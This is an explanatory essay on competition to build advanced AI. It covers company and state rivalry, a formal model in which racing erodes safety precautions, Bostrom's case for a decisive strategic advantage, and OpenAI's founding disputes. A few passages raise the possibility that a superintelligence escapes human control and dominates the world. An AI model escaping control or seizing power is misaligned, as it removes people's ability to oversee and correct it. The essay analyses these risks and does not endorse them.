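# The race to build advanced AI: companies, states, and whether profit or transformation is the goal

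## The contestants, the prize and the two disputed questions

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and above all to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work. American companies lead, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Politicians in Washington treat the race as a contest with China that the United States has to win, and some people inside and outside the companies expect the winner to control the coming century.

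Two questions about the race are in dispute. The first is how much competition determines when developers build and release their systems. Without a close rival, a given model might have appeared later or after more testing. The second is what the developers want from winning. They may seek revenue for its own sake, or as a means to transform society or to hold power over how the transformation turns out.

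### Three contests under one word

The word "race" is used for three different contests. Companies compete with each other for customers, investors, chips and researchers. States, chiefly the United States and China, compete for military and economic strength. Companies and states also compete for control of the technology, including the power to decide what a model may do, who may use it and when it is released.

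Rivalries among companies and among states were both visible by 2018, when *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* described industry research groups competing for a limited pool of talented researchers and states such as China announcing plans for global leadership. The contest between companies and states gets less attention. According to Keep the Future Human, an online essay critical of the race, companies see themselves as responsible stewards of the technology's power, while nations see themselves as guardians who must keep that power from hostile hands, so both want final say over the same systems. In its 2026 statement *Our principles*, OpenAI calls itself "a much larger force in the world" than it was a few years earlier and expects periods when it will have to work with governments on serious safety problems before going further. The passage does not specify who would decide that such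 a period had begun, which is the decision companies and states contest. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the German news site heise online read the statement as a turn away from AGI and towards the question of who holds power.

A move that helps in one contest can hurt in another. When Nvidia, the American chip designer, sells to Chinese developers, it gains revenue and the American state loses part of its lead. 80,000 Hours pointed out in a late 2026 podcast episode that David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", said that "every month counts" against China and also pushed to loosen the limits on Nvidia's sales abroad. Most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models for free, which brings them users around the world but very little money. According to the same episode, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

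As of December 2026, the main contestants are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). All three released new top models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026): Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and the last of the Gemini 4 family on the 18th. Commentators disagree about who is in front. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, names Anthropic and Google, while Parekh (2026), in *AI*, named Anthropic and OpenAI eight days earlier. Meta and SpaceX (which makes Grok) have less influence in the market. China's developers include the large technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, and that American AI computing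 power is roughly 16 times China's.

### The terms

Developers and scholars define AGI differently, so a company could claim to have won the race under one definition while falling short under another. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes the labour market the test. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", and gives no test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher standard, under which AGI performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

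Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They add that it might follow AGI quickly because AI systems could take over the work of building more capable AI systems, with each generation helping to build the next (recursive self-improvement).

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A lead can fall far short of this. The United States has been some months ahead of China for years, but this has not let it dictate to China. A state with a decisive advantage would, as Rendall and colleagues put it, take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy. Scholars use "anarchy" to mean a world in which no authority stands above the states.

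A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time. California's SB 53 defines the term with thresholds a court can measure. *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained 2026* (Secure Privacy, 2026) reports that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will pass the fixed computing threshold without coming close to building the most capable models, so the legal definition will drift away from the everyday meaning.

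The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also separates public release from internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model in its own work. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer must publish a report before it deploys a new frontier model, and a large developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. The distinction matters for dating the race, because release dates record the contest for customers. If recursive self-improvement decides the outcome, the important date is when a developer's own researchers start using the model, and a company could stop releasing models and still be in the race.

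### What there is to win

The most ordinary prize is market share. To win it, a company doesn't need AGI, only models that people will pay more for than they cost to run. Keeping it is harder, because something has to stop customers from leaving. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that anything does. They observe that AI products show few network effects (the gain each user gets from other people using the same product), that users switch between models based on cost and convenience, and that the top places on the leaderboards change monthly. Pejic sees capital as a barrier, because strong models need enormous spending on infrastructure, so whoever can raise the most money can keep the best models. Both views could be right, in which case a few rich companies would share the market without any one of them controlling it.

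A much larger version of the market prize does require AGI. Labour makes up a substantial part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. Keep the Future Human argues that a tool that helps a worker can bring in a modest subscription fee, while a system that replaces the worker can earn something closer to a wage, so even a fraction of the total would come to trillions of dollars a year. A company that cared only about money would therefore have a reason to pursue AGI, so the pursuit is not by itself evidence that a company wants to transform society or rule it.

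To gain the military or economic superiority they talk about, states must turn a lead in AI into weapons, intelligence or growth before a rival can copy it. Arbel and Tokson show how quick copying has been: OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. They concede that a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because those leads depend on factories, capital and unwritten know-how. AI seems to lie somewhere between easy and hard to copy. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers would expect Chinese models to trail by about 13 months based on computing power alone, which is about twice the actual gap. It attributes the difference to distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

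Even a large lead in AI would not decide the contest between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that advanced AI might locate and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could thwart such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Arbel and Tokson write that a lasting military victory would require the leader to conquer its rival, to destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and then watch it continually, or to threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. Few politicians who speak of winning have said that they mean any of these things.

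The third prize is lasting control over how society is ordered, meaning the power to decide who gets the technology, on what terms and under whose rules. It is the most demanding prize because the winner would need something close to superintelligence, a lead that grows instead of shrinking, and a system that does what its owner wants.

People who expect a lead to grow usually point to recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson answer that it would produce a durable advantage only if the returns were exponential, whereas returns in most technologies diminish and the likely bottlenecks are hardware, factories and electricity. Without exponential returns, they argue, competitors would catch up soon after their own systems entered the same cycle. This is a good reply to the idea that a lead lasts by itself, but a weaker one to the idea that a leader could use a temporary lead to stop others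 from following, though that again involves the drastic measures on their list. The winner would also need a system that does what its owner wants. Keep the Future Human argues that no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues warn that one that escaped control might end up at the top of the hierarchy itself. If they are right, no human contestant can win the prize, even though it exists.

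*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) relays the warning that a single company with a decisive advantage could turn economic dominance into political control.

### When rivalry becomes a race

Few rivalries are races. In a 2019 slide deck, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed competitions in AI for research talent, industrial applications and emerging markets. Many of these run at once, and their leaders change. The Centre then asked whether AGI would bring a different dynamic, with no room for many winners. It would be different if there were a prize for being first, a penalty for being second, and rivals who responded to each other's speed.

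The prize and the cost work together. Roughly, what a competitor gains by going faster is

Δp × (F − S),

where Δp is the rise in its chance of coming first, F is what first place is worth to it and S is what second place is worth. If the runner-up does nearly as well as the winner, F − S is small and there is little reason to hurry. The gap is wide in a patent race, since the law gives the winner a monopoly and the runner-up may get nothing for the same invention. Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the contest for AGI as winner-takes-all too, with every entrant paying its own research costs whether it wins or loses, and found that only the most competitive teams would take part. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) looks at what happens when the gap narrows: in its model of two states, shrinking the winner's advantage makes it easier for a mutual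 pause to hold.

In a race, each side's acceleration gives the other a reason to accelerate. If a rival will finish on a certain day whatever anyone else does, a competitor faces a deadline rather than a race, because its own haste does not make the rival hurry. Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster, or to accept more risk, because rivals may get there first. In a model of the contest between states built by RAND, an American policy research institute, each state decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefit of moving first against perceived risks such as an uncontrolled AGI or a war between great powers.

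The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how much of the haste could come from the prize. In the model, three companies compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing goes to research, they would take 69 months. They would slow to the same pace without a rule if every company published its findings immediately, so that none could get ahead. Gan assumed the racing speed and then fitted the strength of the contest to reproduce it. The model therefore shows what a race of that speed would have to involve, and its figures are not measurements.

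The logic is grimmer for states. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* contrasts a normal market, in which nobody builds a product with an even chance of exploding, with a winner-takes-all contest whose prize is in theory the world. The essay concludes that ignoring the risk of extinction is rational because everyone shares it, while only the winner gains supremacy. That conclusion is hasty, because extinction would destroy the winner too. A state has reason to disregard the danger only if it believes its rival will build the system anyway, or if it fears second place about as much as extinction.

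A race can therefore start over a prize that does not exist, if the contestants believe in it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that key decision-makers genuinely appear to think that winning the race to AGI amounts to deciding the fate of humanity, and that this belief is enough to drive up investment. Arbel and Tokson think the prize is small and temporary, but they still fear that talk of a race creates one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat. Such talk can also be premature, since Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

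Closely spaced releases do not settle the question about speed either. The flagships of November 2026 came out within days of one another, but companies that use similar chips and methods might reach similar results at similar times without reacting to one another. Better evidence would be a company moving a release date or shortening a test because of what a rival had done.

### How to tell the motives apart

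Nearly every developer says it wants to benefit humanity and also needs money, so the dispute over what developers want requires exact terms. When its goals conflict, a "revenue first" developer takes the course with the higher expected long-run return. A "transformation first" developer takes the course it expects to bring about the changed society it hopes for, even if the return is lower or somebody else completes the work. A "power first" developer takes the course that keeps decisions about the technology in its own hands, even if that reduces its income or the public benefit.

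Most of the time, all three motives lead to the same actions. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public on the Nasdaq exchange and raised $81.3 billion, the most that any company had raised in a stock-market debut. A developer would have done this whether it wanted profit, needed computing power to cure diseases, or meant to stay ahead of others who might take charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the money "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. He may well be sincere, but the sale doesn't show whether he is. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that people, institutions and societies should shape the future, and not only the companies that build the most capable systems. That doesn't show OpenAI's motive either, because a company with any of the three could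 publish it without giving anything up.

Observers can tell the motives apart only when the goals conflict. OpenAI's charter could create such a conflict, because the company promised to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve safe and beneficial AGI. A developer that put transformation first could accept that outcome, but one that put power first could not, and the response of one that put revenue first would depend on who owned the shares. In more routine conflicts, a company may keep a model for internal use even though it would sell well, or give outside inspectors the authority to stop a release, which reduces its control even if it loses little money. Companies must also choose every day how to use their computing power because, in Gan's model, chips that serve customers cannot do capability or safety research at the same time. Heavy spending on capability research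 reveals little about motive, since it may be an investment in later sales, but safety research beyond what customers, insurers or regulators ask for reveals more.

Restraint is the hardest behaviour to interpret. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic will have to balance growth against calls to slow the development of advanced models. Money and mission may conflict less here than they seem to, because a slowdown that binds everyone can benefit the leading company by preserving its lead. A company that calls for such a rule might therefore hold any of the three motives. It reveals much more about its motives if it slows down alone while its rivals carry on, because it then gives up both revenue and influence.

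## The first theory of an AI race, 2013 to 2018

A developer that takes more care than its rivals may lose the race because of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, presents a small mathematical model of this worry. Rendall and colleagues still cite the report in 2026 for the claim that market competition or an arms race could encourage programmers to loosen restraints.

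### How the model works

In the model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a fixed capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

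A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Enmity need not involve dislike. It is high for a company that would earn little as runner-up and for a developer that wants power for itself. It can be low for a developer that wants a transformed society, if it trusts its rivals to bring about the right kind. OpenAI in effect claimed low enmity when it promised in its charter to count another developer's success as its own.

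Now suppose that every team can see every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team, the follower, by d. The leader chooses safety s. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so it can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It then wins, and can expect a payoff of just under s − d. Undercutting pays if

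s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above d/e without letting the follower overtake it. It has no reason to choose a lower one, because that would only reduce its own chance of success, so its safety is d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, although they state the follower's reasoning in a sentence and don't write out its payoffs. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing its choice alone. The follower chooses a safety level of d/e − d, which is just low enough for it to overtake if the leader becomes any more careful.

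With the teams' skill held fixed and a lead of d = 0.2, the risk of disaster depends on how much the teams mind losing, e. With e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance falls to 50%. With e at 0.2 or below, the leader takes full precautions and the risk disappears.

Racing also leaves both teams worse off in the e = 0.4 case. In equilibrium the leader can expect 0.5 and the follower 0.3. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, and they could expect 1 and 0.6. But that bargain doesn't hold by itself, because a follower facing a fully careful leader can get almost 0.8 by taking fewer precautions. The result is a simple race to the bottom, even though neither team is careless or mistaken about the danger. Armstrong and colleagues imagine the teams getting there in small steps, each trimming its precautions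 a little in response to the other.

### Skill, numbers and knowledge

The overall risk depends on how large the leader's lead is likely to be, so the paper models each team's capability as a random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum µ. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, skill usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little. When µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Higher µ and lower enmity each reduce the risk in every version of the model.

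The versions differ in what the teams know. In the simplest of them, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. Against that, it runs an extra risk of ε in the cases where it wins, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when s = µ/(en), again with a ceiling of 1. The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own capability. Its formulas give these chances of disaster:

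| Teams, enmity and µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. Without this knowledge, a team can't tell whether cutting a precaution will change the result, and often it would be adding risk to a race it was going to win anyway. If it learns that it is weak, it has a reason to gamble. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the follower knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to overtake the leader, and the leader has to give up enough to prevent that.

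Total ignorance is the safest case, but the last row of the table shows that two teams can be safer when everything is public than when each knows only its own strength. Armstrong and colleagues write in the body of the paper that this can happen when skill counts for little and enmity is low. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more the teams know is therefore too strong.

The effect of adding teams also depends on what the teams know and how much skill matters. More teams increase the danger when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and when every team knows them all. When teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. This effect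 appears where the risk is already low, though, and the paper recommends encouraging groups to merge. It also suggests building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and favouring lines of research in which risk-taking gains little. Secrecy might help in some cases, but it can also get in the way of trust.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the real world was close to total ignorance, because research groups knew their own resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. That is less true in 2026, when companies sell their best models to the public and leaderboards rank them, although rivals still can't fully judge a developer's strength because some models are unreleased. If the 2013 model is right, the field has moved from the safest case it describes towards one of the more dangerous ones.

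The political scientist Sarah Kreps seems to take the opposite view in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She traces much of the danger to a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, in which states might miscalculate. Both views could be right, because Kreps is concerned with stability between states, and Armstrong and colleagues with skimped precautions. Two governments that know exactly how close the race is might be less likely to start a war by mistake but more likely to cut safety tests. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments will have such knowledge, since nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles.

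### Where the assumptions give way

The model describes a single race that is run once and has one winner. Critics have doubted for years that AI competition looks like this. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the American security think tank CNAS, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine and expects many overlapping arms races. RAND (2026) divides national competition into five races, including one for AGI and one to adopt AI across the economy. A company that sells a new model every few months can also recover from a bad one. The model therefore fits a final sprint to a system that decides the whole competition much better than it fits ordinary competition for customers, and people disagree about whether such a sprint will happen.

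The model also simplifies the tradeoff between safety and speed by assuming that each increase in safety slows every team by the same amount and that every team knows the odds of disaster. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the web forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that developers may need their systems to be safe in some respects for them to work in the real world. Competition would then erode only the precautions that customers don't notice. A more worrying possibility is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. The model assumes that full precautions (s = 1) guarantee a good result, but without that knowledge no team could choose s = 1, and even teams that wish each other well would be in danger.

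The model has no enforcer, but the same LessWrong discussion raised the idea of adding a government regulator. Suppose every team must keep its safety at 0.5 or above in the worst case described earlier, with d = 0.2 and e = 1. Because the follower can't go below 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.7 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. If the rule binds only the leader, the follower wins with safety just under 0.3. That is still slightly safer than having no rule, but the regulated team has lost, which helps explain why a government might hesitate to regulate its own developers first. A 2019 research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, proposed studying such incentives and institutions systematically, and researchers later used formal models to study whether rivals can agree to slow down.

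### Bostrom's case for a decisive lead

Armstrong and his two colleagues assume that the first AI will be worth racing for. One of them, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued for this at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination.

The argument begins with speed. In the chapter *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, Bostrom writes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction: the effort and skill that go into improving it, which he calls optimization power, divided by its resistance to improvement, or recalcitrance. At first most of the effort comes from people. At a point he calls the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of it, so every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. If I is intelligence, R is a constant recalcitrance and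 k is a constant that turns intelligence into effort, then

dI/dt = kI/R,

and I grows exponentially, doubling again and again in the same length of time. Bostrom thought that the doubling time might be extremely short, even seconds in some scenarios.

He also gave reasons why recalcitrance might fall once a system reaches human level. A single missing insight might have been holding the whole project back. The owner could buy more computers and run more copies. The system could also read the accumulated writing of humanity, and Bostrom imagined one mastering the Library of Congress within weeks. Reading now seems a less plausible source of sudden gains, because developers train language models on vast amounts of text long before the models reach human level. Adding computers remains a more plausible source, although a developer that already uses most of the chips it can get has less room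 to expand quickly.

The value of a lead depends on how long it is relative to the time a project takes to double its capability. If two projects grow at the same rate and one is six months ahead, the leader is 64 times as capable as its rival with a doubling time of one month, but only about 1.4 times as capable with a doubling time of one year. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's online summary of the book's fifth chapter, Bostrom thought that a lead of months could be enough for the frontrunner to stop every other project and establish a singleton, his word for a world order with a single decision-maker. The ratio stays constant while both projects grow at the same rate, so the leader would have to act on its lead in time.

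Much of the best early criticism came from Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Grace pointed out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest share of world output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He also thought that states were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it take over. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but without such a jump he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

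The group's historical examples are less helpful than they first appear. One member cited the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, and others replied that the conquests owed much to disease and large numbers of local allies. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo later answered that an AI could find human allies too. Another example was the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945, but the United States did not try to use it to dominate the world, and was in any case a great power rather than a small research group.

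Kokotajlo (2019) kept hearing the objection that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, that other projects will always be only slightly behind, and that coalitions will form against the frontrunner. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, he argued that gradual progress could still end in domination, though he described his case as an argument by analogy with history. Spying would also shorten a lead, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think it could make any advantage short-lived. Bostrom's conclusion is sound if growth is very fast and nobody sees it coming. Surprise became less likely once governments began to talk about AI as a source of world power.

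### The signals of 2017 and a warning about the word

In 2017 China published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to Digital Watch's *AI governmental initiatives*, the plan called for China to match the most advanced levels in the world by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and be a world leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. That year the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said of AI that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world".

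Putin's sentence had much more influence abroad than Russia's AI industry did. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) described the view as common in the world's capitals and reported that more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives. The Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* (2024) still quoted Putin's sentence as a reason for Britain and the West to lead in AI.

The two signals are fairly weak evidence of a race. China's plan sets a rank to reach by fixed dates, and ten national strategies state some ambition to lead, by Digital Watch's count. Germany aimed only to make "artificial intelligence made in Germany" a recognised mark of quality. Putin described what the winner would gain without committing Russia to any particular speed. But a rival's planners may find such statements more alarming, because a claim that the winner will rule the world implies that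 everyone else could lose a great deal.

Two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, took up this problem in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written in November 2017. Ó hÉigeartaigh had just helped write *Avoiding the Precipice* (2017), an account of a workshop on how to prevent a winner-takes-all race for AGI in which key players might skimp on safety and break their agreements. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the risks of a race, such as corner-cutting on safety and governance or a greater chance of conflict. They also examined the risks of describing AI development as a race, asked how researchers should respond, and looked for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

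In the 2013 model, talk alone could do harm by raising enmity (e), which depends on what teams believe. A speech that persuades a team that a rival's success would be a catastrophe raises e. If the leader stays 0.2 ahead, a rise in e from 0.4 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%, even though no one has built anything new. The follower's fear is enough to cause this increase, because the leader has to respond to it.

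A hawk could reply that this rhetoric only describes the stakes. If a rival's victory would be terrible, e is high whatever anyone says about it, and softer language would only hide the danger. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is therefore strongest where the rhetoric exaggerates what the winner would gain or how hard the other side is trying. They were also warning about what could happen, and did not measure harm that had already occurred.

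Writers still give this warning. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, an article about a 2026 collection of essays from Cambridge, the policy researcher Verity Harding says that AI has no finish line after which a nation has won. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and argues that going fast may not be good even for a purely selfish competitor. The 2013 model allows for this, because a follower whose enmity is smaller than the leader's advantage does best by staying behind and letting the leader be careful. To know it is in this position, the follower would need a realistic estimate of how bad losing would be, and claims that the winner will rule the world make that harder to estimate.

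## Laboratories founded to put mission above profit, 2015 to 2021

OpenAI's founders did not want Google to win the race to build advanced AI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the terms of the 2013 model, Altman had high enmity towards Google, and he responded by adding another team to the race.

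### Keeping AGI from Google

Google had bought DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, in 2014. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid* gives the price as $600 million. According to Fortune (2019), Musk feared that a single company would own AGI. In February 2016 he wrote privately that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because he thought its philosophy was one mind ruling the world.

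Altman's remedy was a nonprofit that would own the technology on the world's behalf. He suggested five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Five people is a small group to trust with AGI, and the plan gives no reason why they would be safer than Google's board. When OpenAI opened in December 2015, it said in its first public post that it aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders".

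OpenAI was competing for researchers before it was publicly announced. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, the founding team members, who had each accepted $175,000, got $100,000 more. Two months later, Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months to get the attention of the field's best researchers.

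Competition for researchers also shaped how open OpenAI was. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote in January 2016 that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. He thought it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AGI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied that he agreed.

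### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders also believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. They had already sold DeepMind to Google, but they proposed giving it the legal structure of a nonprofit. The Verge, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote in May 2021 that Google had rejected the proposal after years of negotiation.

Google had little reason to agree. It was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted products in return. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at about $250 million before the cost of computing, against about $20 billion in profit at Google's parent company. Google could easily pay that sum, but a nonprofit would have found it very hard to raise. The founders' strongest leverage was that they and their researchers could leave, but they would then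 have needed money and chips from someone else.

DeepMind's position weakened further in August 2026. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over day-to-day control, reports directly to Google's chief executive. In *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026), engineers said they feared that the separation between the laboratory and its parent was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

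### The founders' emails

OpenAI soon needed more money than donors were giving it. Musk had insisted on announcing a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google or Facebook was spending, and he promised to cover whatever other donors didn't give. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

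In July 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why this would not be enough. He argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of experiments that run much longer. Hardware therefore limits what a laboratory can discover, because it determines how large a model the laboratory can train in ten days. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips used for training, and wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000. He thought developers could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

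Nine days later Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, agreed completely. He sketched a path on which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company in 2018, and turn into a government project at a later date he marked with question marks.

The founders then fell out over who would run the for-profit company. Musk wanted unequivocal control at first. He said this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, four of whom he would appoint. That would leave him with about a quarter of the influence, the least he would accept. Brockman understood that Musk would also insist on 50 to 60% of the shares.

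On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was really his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the thought of a financial return two or three years away had been driving their own decisions, and that they had neglected the question of control because their shares seemed good enough. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay.

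The emails between OpenAI's founders are the best evidence of motive from the period, because the founders were writing to each other and not to the public. Money, control and the good of humanity all appear as motives, sometimes in the same person. The emails count against the idea that profit alone drove the founders, since people who cared only about returns would have had less reason to fight over who would control a finished AGI. The record is selective, however. The emails were released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's public replies, some passages are blacked out, and much of the bargaining took place by phone or in person.

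Musk left the board in February 2018, after telling the others that OpenAI was certain to fail relative to Google and that only Tesla had any hope of counterbalancing Google. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the dispute as a power struggle that led to Altman becoming chief executive.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's founders had entered the race to prevent someone else from winning it. But in the Charter it published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

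In the 2013 model, the leader skimps on safety only to stay ahead of the follower. If the follower promises to help the leader instead of competing, the leader can take every precaution and still come first. This works only if the leader believes the promise and knows that it qualifies for the help.

OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gave only a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within the next two years. To apply this, OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chances without seeing its best models and methods, and conclude that the rival would get there first. Two laboratories that each thought they were slightly ahead could both keep competing without breaking such a promise.

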